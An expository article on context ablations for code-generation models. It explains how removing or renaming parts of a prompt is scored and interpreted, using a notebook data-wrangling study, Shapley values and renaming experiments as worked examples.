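# Context ablations for code-generation models: finding which inputs a model relies on, and what the tests can and cannot show

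## What a context ablation is and how it is scored

A context ablation is an experiment on a code-generation model, a language model that writes programs. The experimenter removes or changes one part of the model's context, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the results. The context is everything the model receives when it writes code, including instructions, earlier code, comments, table contents, documentation, and tool output. Researchers run these experiments to find out which inputs a model relies on, and engineers run them to decide which inputs are worth supplying.

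Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Data-Wrangling Code Generation in Computational Notebooks*, describe a task small enough to follow in full. A computational notebook, a document that mixes text, code and the results of running the code, holds a table with a column named "smoker". The model must write the next line, which turns that column into an indicator variable, using pandas, the usual Python library for tables. Something like this would do:

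`df["smoke"] = df["smoker"].map({"Yes": 1, "No": 0})`

A context ablation removes pieces of a model's prompt across hundreds of tasks and counts the failures. In an example from Huang, Guo and colleagues, the prompt contains a general instruction to write code that transforms one table into another, code from earlier cells that fixes variable names such as `df`, and the comment "Convert the data in the smoker column to an indicator variable". It also contains the column names and data values of both the current table and the desired one. When they removed pieces of this prompt, their model DataCoder made a different mistake each time. Without column names, it wrote "Smoke" instead of "smoke". Without data values, it had no sign that the entries were "Yes" and "No", and it produced a flag "M". Without the desired table, it called the new column "is_smoker".

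Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) use "context" more narrowly in *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence*, a survey of 146 studies. They mean only information beyond the "raw input", the minimum a task requires. For code generation, the raw input is the description in plain language. The wider sense fits the method better because an experimenter can cut a sentence from the description as easily as a comment from the code.

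### The procedure

The basic procedure for a context ablation is simple, though the details take work. Jarmak (2026) summarizes it in a heading in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*: "Remove the component and rerun the evaluation."

The experimenter first divides the context into parts, and this division determines what the test can find. For example, removing a whole table, removing only its column names, and removing only its values are three different experiments. *RepoScope* (2025), which studies code generation within an existing repository, separates the context into four parts: the functions that call the one to be written, chains of such calls, similar functions, and similar fragments of code.

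The experimenter then writes one version of the prompt for each condition, keeping the model, the sampling settings and any worked examples the same across versions. Something has to replace the removed part, even if it is only a blank, and the choice of replacement can alter the result.

The model then generates code for every task under every condition, preferably more than once. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. When they repeated an identical configuration on one set of databases, the overall success rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, but 19 to 20% of the individual tasks changed outcome between any two runs. They therefore ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

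Running the generated code can also distort the results, because a bug in the test harness can affect one condition more than another. In experiments by Khoeurn and colleagues, one model often omitted the closing brace from tool calls that contained long queries. This lowered scores most in the conditions where the agent had to write whole queries itself, and it reversed the ranking of conditions until the team fixed the parser.

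Finally, the experimenter compares the conditions task by task. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with the full context and 52 without the comments. It may have lost eight tasks and gained none, or lost twenty and gained twelve, and only the paired results can show which happened. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The variance of a difference between two scores is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and since a task that is hard under one condition tends to be hard under the other, the covariance is usually positive and reduces the variance usefully. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing cuts the variance by a third without any extra model runs. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), also averaging repeated answers to each question lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

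A context ablation changes only the model's input. The term "ablation" comes from lesion studies of neural networks, in which researchers disable parts of the network itself.

### From scores to effects

Let D be the full set of inputs, S any subset of D, and v(S) the model's score when only the inputs in S are present. This notation comes from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which showed that 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models all work by removing inputs. In that paper, v(S) is the negative of the model's average loss over a dataset. If the loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a solved one, v(S) equals the share of tasks solved minus 1. The constant cancels in any comparison, so for code v(S) can be the share of tasks solved.

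Two measures of an input i are in common use:

- the loss when i leaves the full set: v(D) − v(D without i);
- the gain when i joins a smaller set: v(S with i) − v(S).

*RepoScope* measures the loss from removing each of its four parts one at a time. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) also measures the loss, and removing similar code from the prompt lowered the success rate by 6.5% to 23.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) measures the gain instead, using variants that each add only one component to a baseline prompt for code that handles errors. Adding just a list of the methods and fields that may legally appear brought a large improvement. Covert and colleagues define the gain relative to an empty set, but in code generation the starting set nearly always includes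 the instruction, since without it the model has no task.

The two measures can contradict each other. For example, a model might solve 20% of tasks when the name "smoker" is missing from the prompt, and 60% when it appears in a comment, the table header, or both. Removing just one of the two from the full prompt then leaves the score unchanged, although adding either to the bare prompt raises it by 40 points. The reverse happens when two inputs are useful only together, so that the model solves 60% with both and 20% otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score by 40 points, but adding just one to the bare prompt has no effect. Both are cases of interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on which others are present. A complete account would need v(S) for every subset. For five inputs, that takes 32 conditions, which few studies run, compared with six for removing one input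 at a time.

Removing inputs cumulatively takes less compute. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used this design to test Claude Opus 5 at eight levels of context on nine tasks from published studies, for which the model had to build simple reference methods. The median score was 0.88 with the full paper text and data. It fell to 0.83 and then 0.82 as paper text was removed, to 0.80 and 0.62 with fewer rows of training data, to 0.17 with no training data, and to 0.00 without the test inputs. Only the last three levels differed significantly from the first, which is not surprising with nine tasks. Because the text was removed before the data, the small drop shows how much the text helps a model that has the data, but not how much it would help a model that has none.

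### Scoring the code

The generated code can be scored in several ways. The strictest is exact match, the share of tasks on which the generated code is identical to a reference solution. Other metrics give partial credit for similar text. Edit similarity counts the character changes needed to turn one program into the other, and CodeBLEU averages four measures of overlap, two of wording, one of syntax and one of data flow.

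Execution scores ignore the text and look at what the program does. Execution accuracy is the share of tasks on which the generated code, when run, gives the same result as the reference code; in the notebook task, the same table. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single generated program solves, with tests as the judge. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made standard: a task counts as solved if any of k programs passes. To reduce the noise they generated n programs per task, counted the c that passed, and computed

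1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n contain no correct one. For k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n, the plain proportion that passed.

The smoker line shows why the two families of score come apart. A model might write

`df["smoke"] = (df["smoker"] == "Yes").astype(int)`

and produce the same table from a column of "Yes" and "No". Exact match gives it nothing and execution accuracy gives it full credit. If instead the model copies the reference line but writes "Smoker" with a capital, the text differs by one character and the program crashes. Chen and colleagues found the same thing at scale with BLEU, an older text-overlap score from machine translation: programs that did the wrong thing often scored above programs that did the right thing.

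In an ablation, this bias tends to make text scores overstate the importance of inputs that affect style and understate the importance of inputs that determine a single essential token. The model can pick up the notebook owner's style from earlier code, so removing that code can change the wording of a correct answer and lower its text score even though the program still works. A column name may determine only one word of the answer, so removing it may barely change the text score even though the program fails without it.

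Huang, Guo and colleagues added the input table to a prompt that held only code and text. Exact match for GPT-3.5, a model long since surpassed, fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, while execution accuracy rose from 22.6% to 25.0%. On their 1,654 test tasks, the fall amounts to about three tasks and could easily be chance, while the rise amounts to about forty. Anyone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the table was useless.

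Most recent work on code generation evaluates models mainly by running the code they generate. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its main measure and text similarity as a supplement, because similarity varies even among correct programs. *In Line with Context* (2026), however, rejected pass@k for code inside repositories because its scores varied considerably between runs. This variation is a real problem, but repeating the runs seems a better remedy than switching to a score that measures something else.

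Execution scores also have limits. Tests catch only the faults they exercise, so *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) checks multithreaded programs with a tool that works through the possible thread orderings, up to a set bound. Two execution scores can also move in opposite directions after the same change. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), coding agents created a repository either from an empty workspace or from a skeleton of its structure. With the skeleton, Claude Code's share of full passes rose from 22.4% to 31.0%, and Codex's rose by the same 8.6 points, but fewer of the repositories built successfully.

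### Three questions behind one number

Even with a good score, people ask a single difference to settle matters that have little to do with one another.

A model uses, or relies on, an input if its output would change when that input changed and the rest stayed the same. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) formally defines reliance for prediction models as the model's error after one input is scrambled, so that it carries no information about the answer, divided by the model's original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Any measure based on scores is coarser than the first definition, because a model can switch from one correct line to another, which changes its output but not its score.

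An input is necessary if no person or machine could work out the correct answer from what remains. This is a property of the task, not of the model. In the smoker example, only the finished table shows that the new column must be called "smoke". Without the table, "is_smoker" is a sensible name, so a competent analyst would fail just as the model does. The comment is unnecessary because the tables before and after already show what has to happen. A model that failed without the comment would be relying on something it did not need. A model can also score no worse without a necessary input because it is too weak to do the task even with it.

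Whether supplying an input would help in practice depends on what a working system would do without it and on how many tokens it adds to the prompt. *RepoScope* found that callers and call chains contributed the most per prompt token, and similar code fragments the least. An agent that can open files may gain little from having their contents in its prompt. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no effect on correctness from how its agents received a repository's context file.

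### Three views of the result

Researchers disagree about what a drop in the score means. The most common view is that it shows reliance on the removed input, so a model whose score falls more without column names than without data values relies more on the names. Huang, Guo and colleagues interpret their notebook results this way, and *RepoScope* ranks its four parts the same way.

A second group holds that ablations, especially renaming tests, show that models rely on names more than on what the program does. *When Names Disappear* (2025) is the main statement of this view. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also support it.

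The third view is that the result depends on what replaces the removed part, so the same input can seem unused with one replacement and essential with another. This view goes back to Covert and colleagues, who argue that every method that removes inputs has to choose how to remove them. Khoeurn and colleagues now defend it for agents that write database queries.

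## The case for reading a drop in accuracy as reliance

The view that a drop in accuracy shows reliance follows closely from the definition of reliance, because a context ablation changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The experimenter decides which prompts contain the input, so no hidden third factor can explain the difference in accuracy. If a model solves 42% of tasks with column names and 28% without them, then, apart from run-to-run noise, removing the names must have changed its output on at least 14% of the tasks. The real share is probably higher, because some outputs change but stay wrong, and a few wrong answers become right.

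In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers ask a model which of three parts of a prompt most affects its answer, and they count as correct the part whose removal changes the answer most often. One prompt is an arithmetic problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. Removing the instruction to convert the units changed all five sampled answers. Removing the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds changed only one of the five, although the model had nothing left to calculate with. It guessed small numbers of hours, and four of the five guesses happened to match the original answer. So a changed output is much stronger evidence that a model relies on an input than an unchanged output is that it doesn't.

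Studies of code generation often treat the size of the change in accuracy as a measure of how well the model uses an input. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, the signatures for creating error objects helped as clearly as the list of available methods and fields, but a record of which lines the tests run helped only when the model had five or ten attempts. The paper's explanation is that the model can put the listed names straight into its code, but must first translate the behaviour described in the record into code. Li and colleagues likewise use their ablations of worked examples to advise on what such examples should contain.

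### The notebook study

Huang and colleagues scored nine versions of the prompt on the same tasks in their notebook study, the source of the smoker task. Both models in the ablations, DataCoder and GPT-3.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform, but the comparison is enough to check whether the drops in accuracy behave like measures of reliance.

The dataset, CoCoNote, contains 58,221 tasks: 54,567 for training, 2,000 for development and 1,654 for testing. The tasks come from public GitHub notebooks that run on Python 3 and load a data file with pandas. Huang and colleagues also downloaded the data files, and dropped any notebook whose files they could not get.

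They needed to know what each table looked like at a particular moment, which saved notebooks usually don't record. To find these moments, they followed one table variable in each notebook from its creation to its final use in a chart or a statistic. Analysts often display a table before and after working on it, for example with `df.head()`, so they treated the code between two consecutive displays as one task. They then replayed the notebook from top to bottom in a sandbox and recorded the table just before and just after that code ran. They discarded any notebook that crashed or had a cell that ran for more than 300 seconds. They also removed tasks in which the two recorded tables were identical, and test tasks whose solution appeared in the context of a training or development example.

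Each task therefore comes with four inputs: earlier code, text, the table before the step (the input table) and the table after it (the output table). The text includes comments from the cell the model has to write, such as the one about the smoker column. The output table is a more unusual input, since an analyst who has not yet written the code would have to make up a sample of the result by hand. Huang and colleagues defend it as programming by example, in which the user shows the desired result instead of describing it.

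DataCoder is a small model with 305 million parameters. The team built it from an existing code model, CodeT5, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the CoCoNote training tasks. It has two encoders, one that reads code and text and one that reads tables. Each accepts at most 512 tokens, and the table encoder receives only the first five rows of each table. GPT-3.5 had no extra training. Its prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples drawn at random from the training tasks.

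The table gives execution accuracy, in percent, for every condition that Huang and colleagues report.

| Removed | What the model still had | DataCoder | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Code, text, both tables | 42.2 | 40.1 |
| Data values | Code, text, column names | 38.2 | 34.5 |
| Text | Code, both tables | 35.1 | 34.9 |
| Input table | Code, text, output table | 34.5 | 29.4 |
| Column names | Code, text, data values | 28.2 | 26.0 |
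| Output table | Code, text, input table | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Both tables | Code, text | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Code | Text, both tables | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Code and text | Both tables | 5.4 | 7.6 |

Column names matter far more than data values. DataCoder loses 14.0 points without the names and 4.0 without the values, and GPT-3.5 loses 14.1 and 5.6. Huang and colleagues explain that a model has to know which columns exist, because code that refers to a missing column crashes. Values help the model work out what the step did, because it can compare the table before and after.

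Earlier code matters most. Without it, DataCoder's accuracy falls to 9.6%, even with the text and both tables. The new line has to use the notebook's variable names and the libraries already loaded, and a table does not show the name of the variable that holds it.

The smoker task makes the link between the drops and the missing inputs easier to believe, because each of DataCoder's mistakes concerned a detail that the removed input would have supplied. Without the input table, for instance, it invented the value it was supposed to convert. If removing text had simply confused the model, its mistakes would probably have matched the missing information less closely. But Huang and colleagues picked this single task as an illustration, and a count of error types across all 1,654 tasks would be much stronger evidence.

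The results are also similar for the two models, which differ greatly in size and training. The nine conditions rank in the same order for both, except that text and data values are swapped, and those two conditions are only 0.4 points apart for GPT-3.5. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to DataCoder's design. The similarity could also mean that the scores depend more on the tasks than on the models, and human programmers, too, could solve fewer of the tasks when they had fewer of the inputs.

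The drop for text is harder to interpret than the others. DataCoder loses 7.1 points without text, and Huang and colleagues suggest that text helps so little because programmers often write no comments or descriptions. If they are right, 7.1 points is an average over tasks with useful text and tasks with hardly any. If only half of the tasks had a useful comment, the drop on those tasks would be about 14 points, the same as for column names. A small average drop can therefore occur even when a model relies strongly on an input, if that input is often missing.

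### How precise the drops are

Huang and colleagues report the scores without error bars, but the number of tasks is enough for a rough estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, each either solved or failed, as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.422 and *n* = 1,654, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so DataCoder's full score is 42.2 ± 2.4.

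The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two scores is to add the squares of their standard errors and take the square root. This ignores that both conditions used the same tasks, so the margins are probably too wide. The main result holds even with these margins, since DataCoder scores 10.0 ± 3.2 points higher without data values than without column names. The 4.0-point drop from removing the values is less certain, with a margin of ± 3.3 points.

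The smallest effect in the study, that of adding the input table to code and text, could easily be noise. The table raises DataCoder's score by 1.4 points and GPT-3.5's by 2.4, each with a margin of error of 2.9. If results under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison would shrink both margins to about 2 points. GPT-3.5's gain would then be significant, but DataCoder's would not.

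Other sources of error can make the uncertainty larger than the formula gives. One notebook can supply several tasks, and a model that misreads the notebook may fail all of them, so 1,654 tasks may carry less information than 1,654 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, correcting for such groups raises the standard errors on three benchmarks by a factor of between 1.1 and 3. The formula also leaves out random variation between training runs, which could matter for a fine-tuned model such as DataCoder.

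### Effects that do not add up

The drops are harder to defend as measures of how much each input contributes. The input table adds 1.4 points to DataCoder's score when the model has only code and text (from 22.4 to 23.8), but 7.7 points when it also has the output table (from 34.5 to 42.2). The difference between these two gains is the size of the interaction:

(42.2 − 34.5) − (23.8 − 22.4) = 6.3 points.

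For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 10.7 − 2.4 = 8.3 points. Both interactions are clearly above zero, with margins of error of about 4.4 and 4.3 points. These margins are wider than before because each interaction combines four scores.

We would expect this if the model learns what a step does by comparing the table before and after, since that comparison needs both tables. Huang and colleagues note that the output table usually contains everything in the input table, for example when a step only adds a column. That helps to explain why removing the output table lowers accuracy more. But the output table can't contain everything in the input table for every task, or adding the input table to it would not help. When a step overwrites a column, for instance, only the input table shows the old values.

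So nobody can say how much the input table contributes without saying what else is in the prompt. The same problem appears on a larger scale when the inputs form three groups: code, text and data (the two tables together). Starting from the full prompt, DataCoder loses

- 32.6 points without the code,
- 19.8 points without the data,
- 7.1 points without the text.

These losses sum to 59.5 points, more than the model's original score of 42.2. For GPT-3.5, they sum to 52.4 points, and the original score was 40.1. The losses therefore can't be shares of the model's success, because shares can't sum to more than the whole.

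The excess comes from counting the same tasks more than once. If a task needs both the code and the data, the model fails it when either is missing, so the task adds to both drops. The scores give a minimum for how often this happened. DataCoder solved 42.2% of the tasks with everything provided. It lost at least 32.6 points without the code and at least 19.8 without the data. The two groups of lost tasks must therefore overlap by at least 32.6 + 19.8 − 42.2 = 10.2 points, or about 169 tasks. For each of these, attributing the success entirely to the code is as justified as attributing it entirely to the data.

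Adding inputs one at a time avoids the double counting, because the steps always sum to the final score, but the gain credited to each input then depends on the order. Adding the data first raises DataCoder from its no-context score, presumably close to zero, to 5.4%, while adding it last raises the score by 19.8 points.

### Shapley values

The usual remedy is to average over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team whose members help one another. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply it to a model's predictive performance. With *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

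φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The second is the gain in score from adding *i* to S. The values always sum to the difference between the score with every input and the score with none, so each can be treated as an input's share of that difference. If a task needs code, data and text together, each gets a third of the credit.

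For three groups of inputs, the formula needs scores for eight combinations. Huang and colleagues measured five, leaving out code alone, text alone and no context. If the two tables are treated as separate inputs, there are sixteen combinations and nine are missing, including each table on its own and each table with only the code or only the text.

The five measured scores still settle more than one might expect. When the formula compares two of three inputs, most of the terms cancel:

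φ(code) − φ(data) = ½[v(code) − v(data)] + ½[v(code, text) − v(data, text)].

With DataCoder's scores, the right-hand side is half of v(code) plus 3.7 points. A score cannot be negative, so code ranks above data whatever the results of the missing runs. By the same method, data ranks above text unless the model solves more than 18.1% of the tasks with text alone. That is very unlikely, since it solves only 9.6% with text and both tables. The order is therefore code, data, text, the same as the order of the drops, and GPT-3.5's scores give the same result.

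The sizes of the Shapley values remain unknown. Suppose that the model solves 18% of the tasks with code alone, 1% with text alone and 0% with no context. The Shapley values are then 25.4 points for code, 12.7 for data and 4.1 for text. If the model solves only 10% with code alone, they become 22.7, 14.0 and 5.5. Both sets sum to 42.2 points, and every value is well below the corresponding drop in accuracy.

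In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five AI agent components, though on question answering and arithmetic rather than code. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, tool calling accounted for 70% of the sum of the Shapley values on the question-answering benchmark, ignoring signs. An instruction to plan had a negative Shapley value, so adding it lowered the score on average. Adding up one fixed effect per component explained 92% of the variation in the 32 scores. Interactions as large as those in the notebook study are therefore not inevitable, but only testing combinations can rule them out.

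In *RepoShapley*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a less compute-intensive way to choose among up to ten snippets from other files in a repository for code completion. Some snippets are useful only in combination, such as the declaration of an interface and the code that implements it, while others conflict, such as old and new versions of the same library function. Ten snippets form 1,024 combinations, too many to run through the model for every task. Huo and colleagues instead measure each snippet's effect once, on its own, and put the results into a simple formula in which helpful snippets bring diminishing returns and harmful ones count against them. They compute exact Shapley values for that formula, then test a short list of promising combinations on the real model. This last step matters because measuring snippets one at a time cannot reveal a pair that works only together.

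Shapley values can also measure changes in the output directly. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) divide a prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each constraint. They run the model with different parts present and score the code by its similarity to the original output instead of its correctness. This is closer to the definition of reliance than a drop in accuracy is, but it also registers changes that nobody would care about.

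Some statisticians doubt that the averaging in Shapley values achieves much. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with the simple loss from leaving an input out, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. A drop of 7.2 means that the share of tasks the model solves falls by 7.2 percentage points when the input is missing. The paper also finds no clear reason why the importance of an input should depend on every smaller set of inputs, or why importance should add up when inputs interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which every input receives an equal share of the model's output, whatever its value. This is of little help to someone who wants to know which change would have the largest effect.

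These objections seem right for the notebook study. Shapley values would divide the 42.2 points neatly but hide the most interesting result, that the two tables contribute much more together than separately. The original nine scores show this directly.

### One trained model or several

The meaning of a drop in DataCoder's accuracy also depends on whether Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again for each reduced input, which they do not say. They call the model in these tests "the finetuned DataCoder", which suggests they used a single model but does not confirm it.

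Covert and colleagues distinguish between how much a particular trained model gets from a set of inputs and how much the best possible model could get from them. Removing an input from a fixed model's prompt addresses the first question, while training a new model without that input comes closer to addressing the second.

Suppose first that Huang and colleagues used one fixed DataCoder. Its 14.0-point drop without column names then shows that this model depends on them. Part of the drop may come from distribution shift, since the model had trained only on tables with names.

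If they fine-tuned a new model for each condition, the 14.0-point drop instead shows that even a model that had learned to work without the names in the tables could not make up for them from the other inputs. For example, if the earlier code contains `df["smoker"]`, a fixed model may still fail when the table header is removed, because it learned to look for names there. A new model could learn to take the name from the code, and the drop on that task would vanish. Retraining would therefore usually make the drops smaller. Each score would also belong to a different model, so the drop would reflect the information in the inputs more than any one model's reliance on them.

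The GPT-3.5 results avoid this difficulty because only the prompt changed. GPT-3.5 lost 14.1 points without column names and 17.5 without the tables, close to DataCoder's 14.0 and 19.8. The GPT-3.5 results are therefore better evidence that a model relied on these inputs.

### Choosing what to put in a prompt

Much of this doesn't matter for practical questions. An engineer deciding whether to keep the table in a working prompt wants to know how many more tasks the model will fail without it, and the drop in accuracy measures this. The engineer does not need to know whether the model fails because it relied on the table, because nobody could solve the task without it, or because the shorter prompt looks unfamiliar. All of these failures will also occur in use, as long as the table is removed from the real prompt in the same way as from the test prompt.

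A Shapley value would be a worse guide because it averages over prompts that no engineer would send, such as two tables with no code and no text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using Shapley values to select inputs. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the rules behind them do not guarantee a good selection.

The test has to start from the prompt that people will actually use. In the notebook study, the input table adds 7.7 points to DataCoder's score if the prompt also has a sample of the result. Most analysts will not have written a sample, so the relevant figure for them is 1.4 points, which may not be a real effect. The drop from removing one input also doesn't predict what happens when several are removed at once. In repeated runs on question answering, Liu found that an agent with all five components scored 0.177 on a scale from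 0 to 1. Removing only its memory changed the score to 0.170, and removing only its self-review changed it to 0.181. With only its tools, the agent scored 0.233, an increase that neither single removal gave reason to expect.

For a single cut, though, the drops in accuracy are easy to use. Five rows from each of two 13-column tables contain 130 values and 26 column names. Removing the values lowered DataCoder's accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the names lowered it by 14.0, so an engineer short of prompt space with that model should have cut the rows and kept the headers.

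## The case that models depend on names more than on what the program does

In the notebook study, removing the column names took away facts that the model needed to write code that runs. Renaming is a gentler ablation. The experimenter changes the names throughout a program, and the program still does exactly what it did before. Take this function:

`def average(prices): return sum(prices) / len(prices)`

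An experimenter could make its names meaningless or false:

`def f(a): return sum(a) / len(a)`

`def largest(dates): return sum(dates) / len(dates)`

For the list 2, 4, 6, all three versions return 4. A model that relies on what the program does should therefore score the same on all three. If its score falls, the names must have affected its answers. Some researchers go further and conclude that models depend on names more than on what the program does.

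### Early evidence

The idea predates today's language models. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 14 million Java methods to suggest a method's name from its body. The network received each body as a set of paths through its syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. Each path connected two values, such as variable names or keywords. In one test, Alon and colleagues replaced either the values or the paths with a fixed "unknown" symbol. They scored each suggestion from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the real method name. The network scored 58.4 with everything visible, 40.6 with only the values, and 12.3 with only the paths.

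Alon and colleagues list this dependence on names among the network's limitations. They trained it on popular open-source projects, where programmers usually choose names well, so it learned to use them. That seems reasonable for this task, because a method that contains a variable `reversedList` probably reverses a list, and a programmer naming the method would look at the variables too. As with DataCoder, distribution shift may also explain part of the fall.

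Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2022), in *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, ran a similar test on code-generation models. They divided each programming problem into a function name, a description and some examples. Then they replaced the function name with `func`, deleted keywords from the description, or dropped the examples. To keep the problems solvable, they deleted a keyword only if something with a similar meaning remained elsewhere. For instance, they could delete "list" if the examples showed a list.

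On average, replacing the function name cut the models' scores by 19% of their original value. Deleting all the permitted keywords cut them by 22%, and doing both cut them by about 40%. The losses varied widely between models. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, pass@1 for CodeGen-Mono fell from 42.3% to 24.0% without the function name. For Codex, the strongest model in the study, it fell only from 60.1% to 57.9%.

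Mouselinos and colleagues attribute the effect of the function name to memorization, in which the model copies code that it saw under a similar name in training. This may explain some of the failures, but a function name also describes the task. Their results for Codex on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, suggest that the model uses this description. Replacing the name lowered the score by 4.9 points and deleting the keywords lowered it by 12.3, but doing both lowered it by 25.2, more than the two drops combined. The model could partly make up for the loss of one by using the other, as we would expect if both carried information about the task.

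It is also unclear how many of the altered problems remained solvable. Mouselinos and colleagues used a language model to assess how plausible the problems looked as text, but a problem can look plausible and still leave out information a programmer needs to solve it.

### Reading renamed code

*When Names Disappear* avoids most of this difficulty by testing models mainly on reading code. In its main task, output prediction, the model receives a complete program and a test call, reasons step by step, and states the result. The program alone determines the answer, so renaming cannot remove any information the model needs.

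The team took Python programs from two benchmarks, ClassEval, whose classes resemble everyday software, and LiveCodeBench, which has solutions to competition problems. In a first experiment, renaming lowered pass@1 from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The paper doesn't say which model produced these scores.

The main experiment compared four ways of renaming:

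- numbered names, such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`;
- look-alike names, which differ only in characters that are easy to confuse, such as `lI1l` and `l1Il`;
- names from an unrelated field, such as medical terms in a program that has nothing to do with medicine;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

The team kept only programs with high cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program), which left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran each test five times on four models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average pass@1, in percent.

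| Model | Original | Numbered | Look-alike | Unrelated | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
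| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming lowered the score in 31 of 32 comparisons, so names clearly affect how well these models predict outputs. The size of each effect is much less certain. With 37 programs, each program counts for 2.7 points. If the results before and after renaming have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for one model's drop is roughly 12 points on ClassEval and 6 on LiveCodeBench. On ClassEval, only DeepSeek V3's loss of 20.7 points under look-alike names exceeds that margin. The paper's description of double-digit drops for nearly all models on LiveCodeBench is somewhat exaggerated, since only 6 of the 16 drops reach 10 points.

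Of the four renaming schemes, misleading names lowered LiveCodeBench scores the least, by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 for numbered names, 9.4 for unrelated names and 14.1 for look-alikes. This is surprising, because misleading names should do the most damage if a model takes a function's purpose from its name. Look-alike names suggest nothing false about the program, but they are hard to tell apart, and most people would struggle with them too. A model that otherwise traces the code correctly can still confuse two variables. The largest drops in the study are therefore weak evidence that models depend on what names mean.

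The team also looked for memorized answers. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed each program's correct output, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. With the original names, GPT-4o did so on 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick on 9. With look-alike names, each did so on 5. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so on 2 and Llama 4 Maverick on 3.

These cases are shortcuts, because a model that traced the code would be very unlikely to produce the old output. But shortcuts explain little of the results in the table. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's memorized answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell by only 0.6 points, apparently because it could work out most of those outputs anyway.

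### When a name is good evidence

One objection to this argument is that names carry real information. Programmers choose them to tell readers what the code does, and readers use them. A misleading name is worse than no name because it removes a useful cue and adds false evidence. A model that does badly with misleading names may simply be relying on a cue that is nearly always accurate.

Whether a reader should trust a name depends on how well the reader can trace code. Suppose tracing gives the right answer 80% of the time, a guess from the name is right 90% of the time, and the two go wrong independently. The name is right and the tracing wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the reader should go with the name when the two disagree. If tracing is right 99% of the time, the figures become 0.9% and 9.9%, and the reader should go with the code.

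A model can reasonably use names as evidence when its own tracing of the code is unreliable, but doing so is a bad shortcut when tracing would have been more reliable. If models use names reasonably, they should depend on them less as they get better at tracing.

The results for LiveCodeBench fit this prediction fairly well. DeepSeek V3 solved 99.3% of the original programs and lost 0.7 points with numbered names, while Llama 4 Maverick solved 80.2% and lost 14.9 points. Qwen3-Coder fits less well, since it also solved 99.3% but lost 4.8 points.

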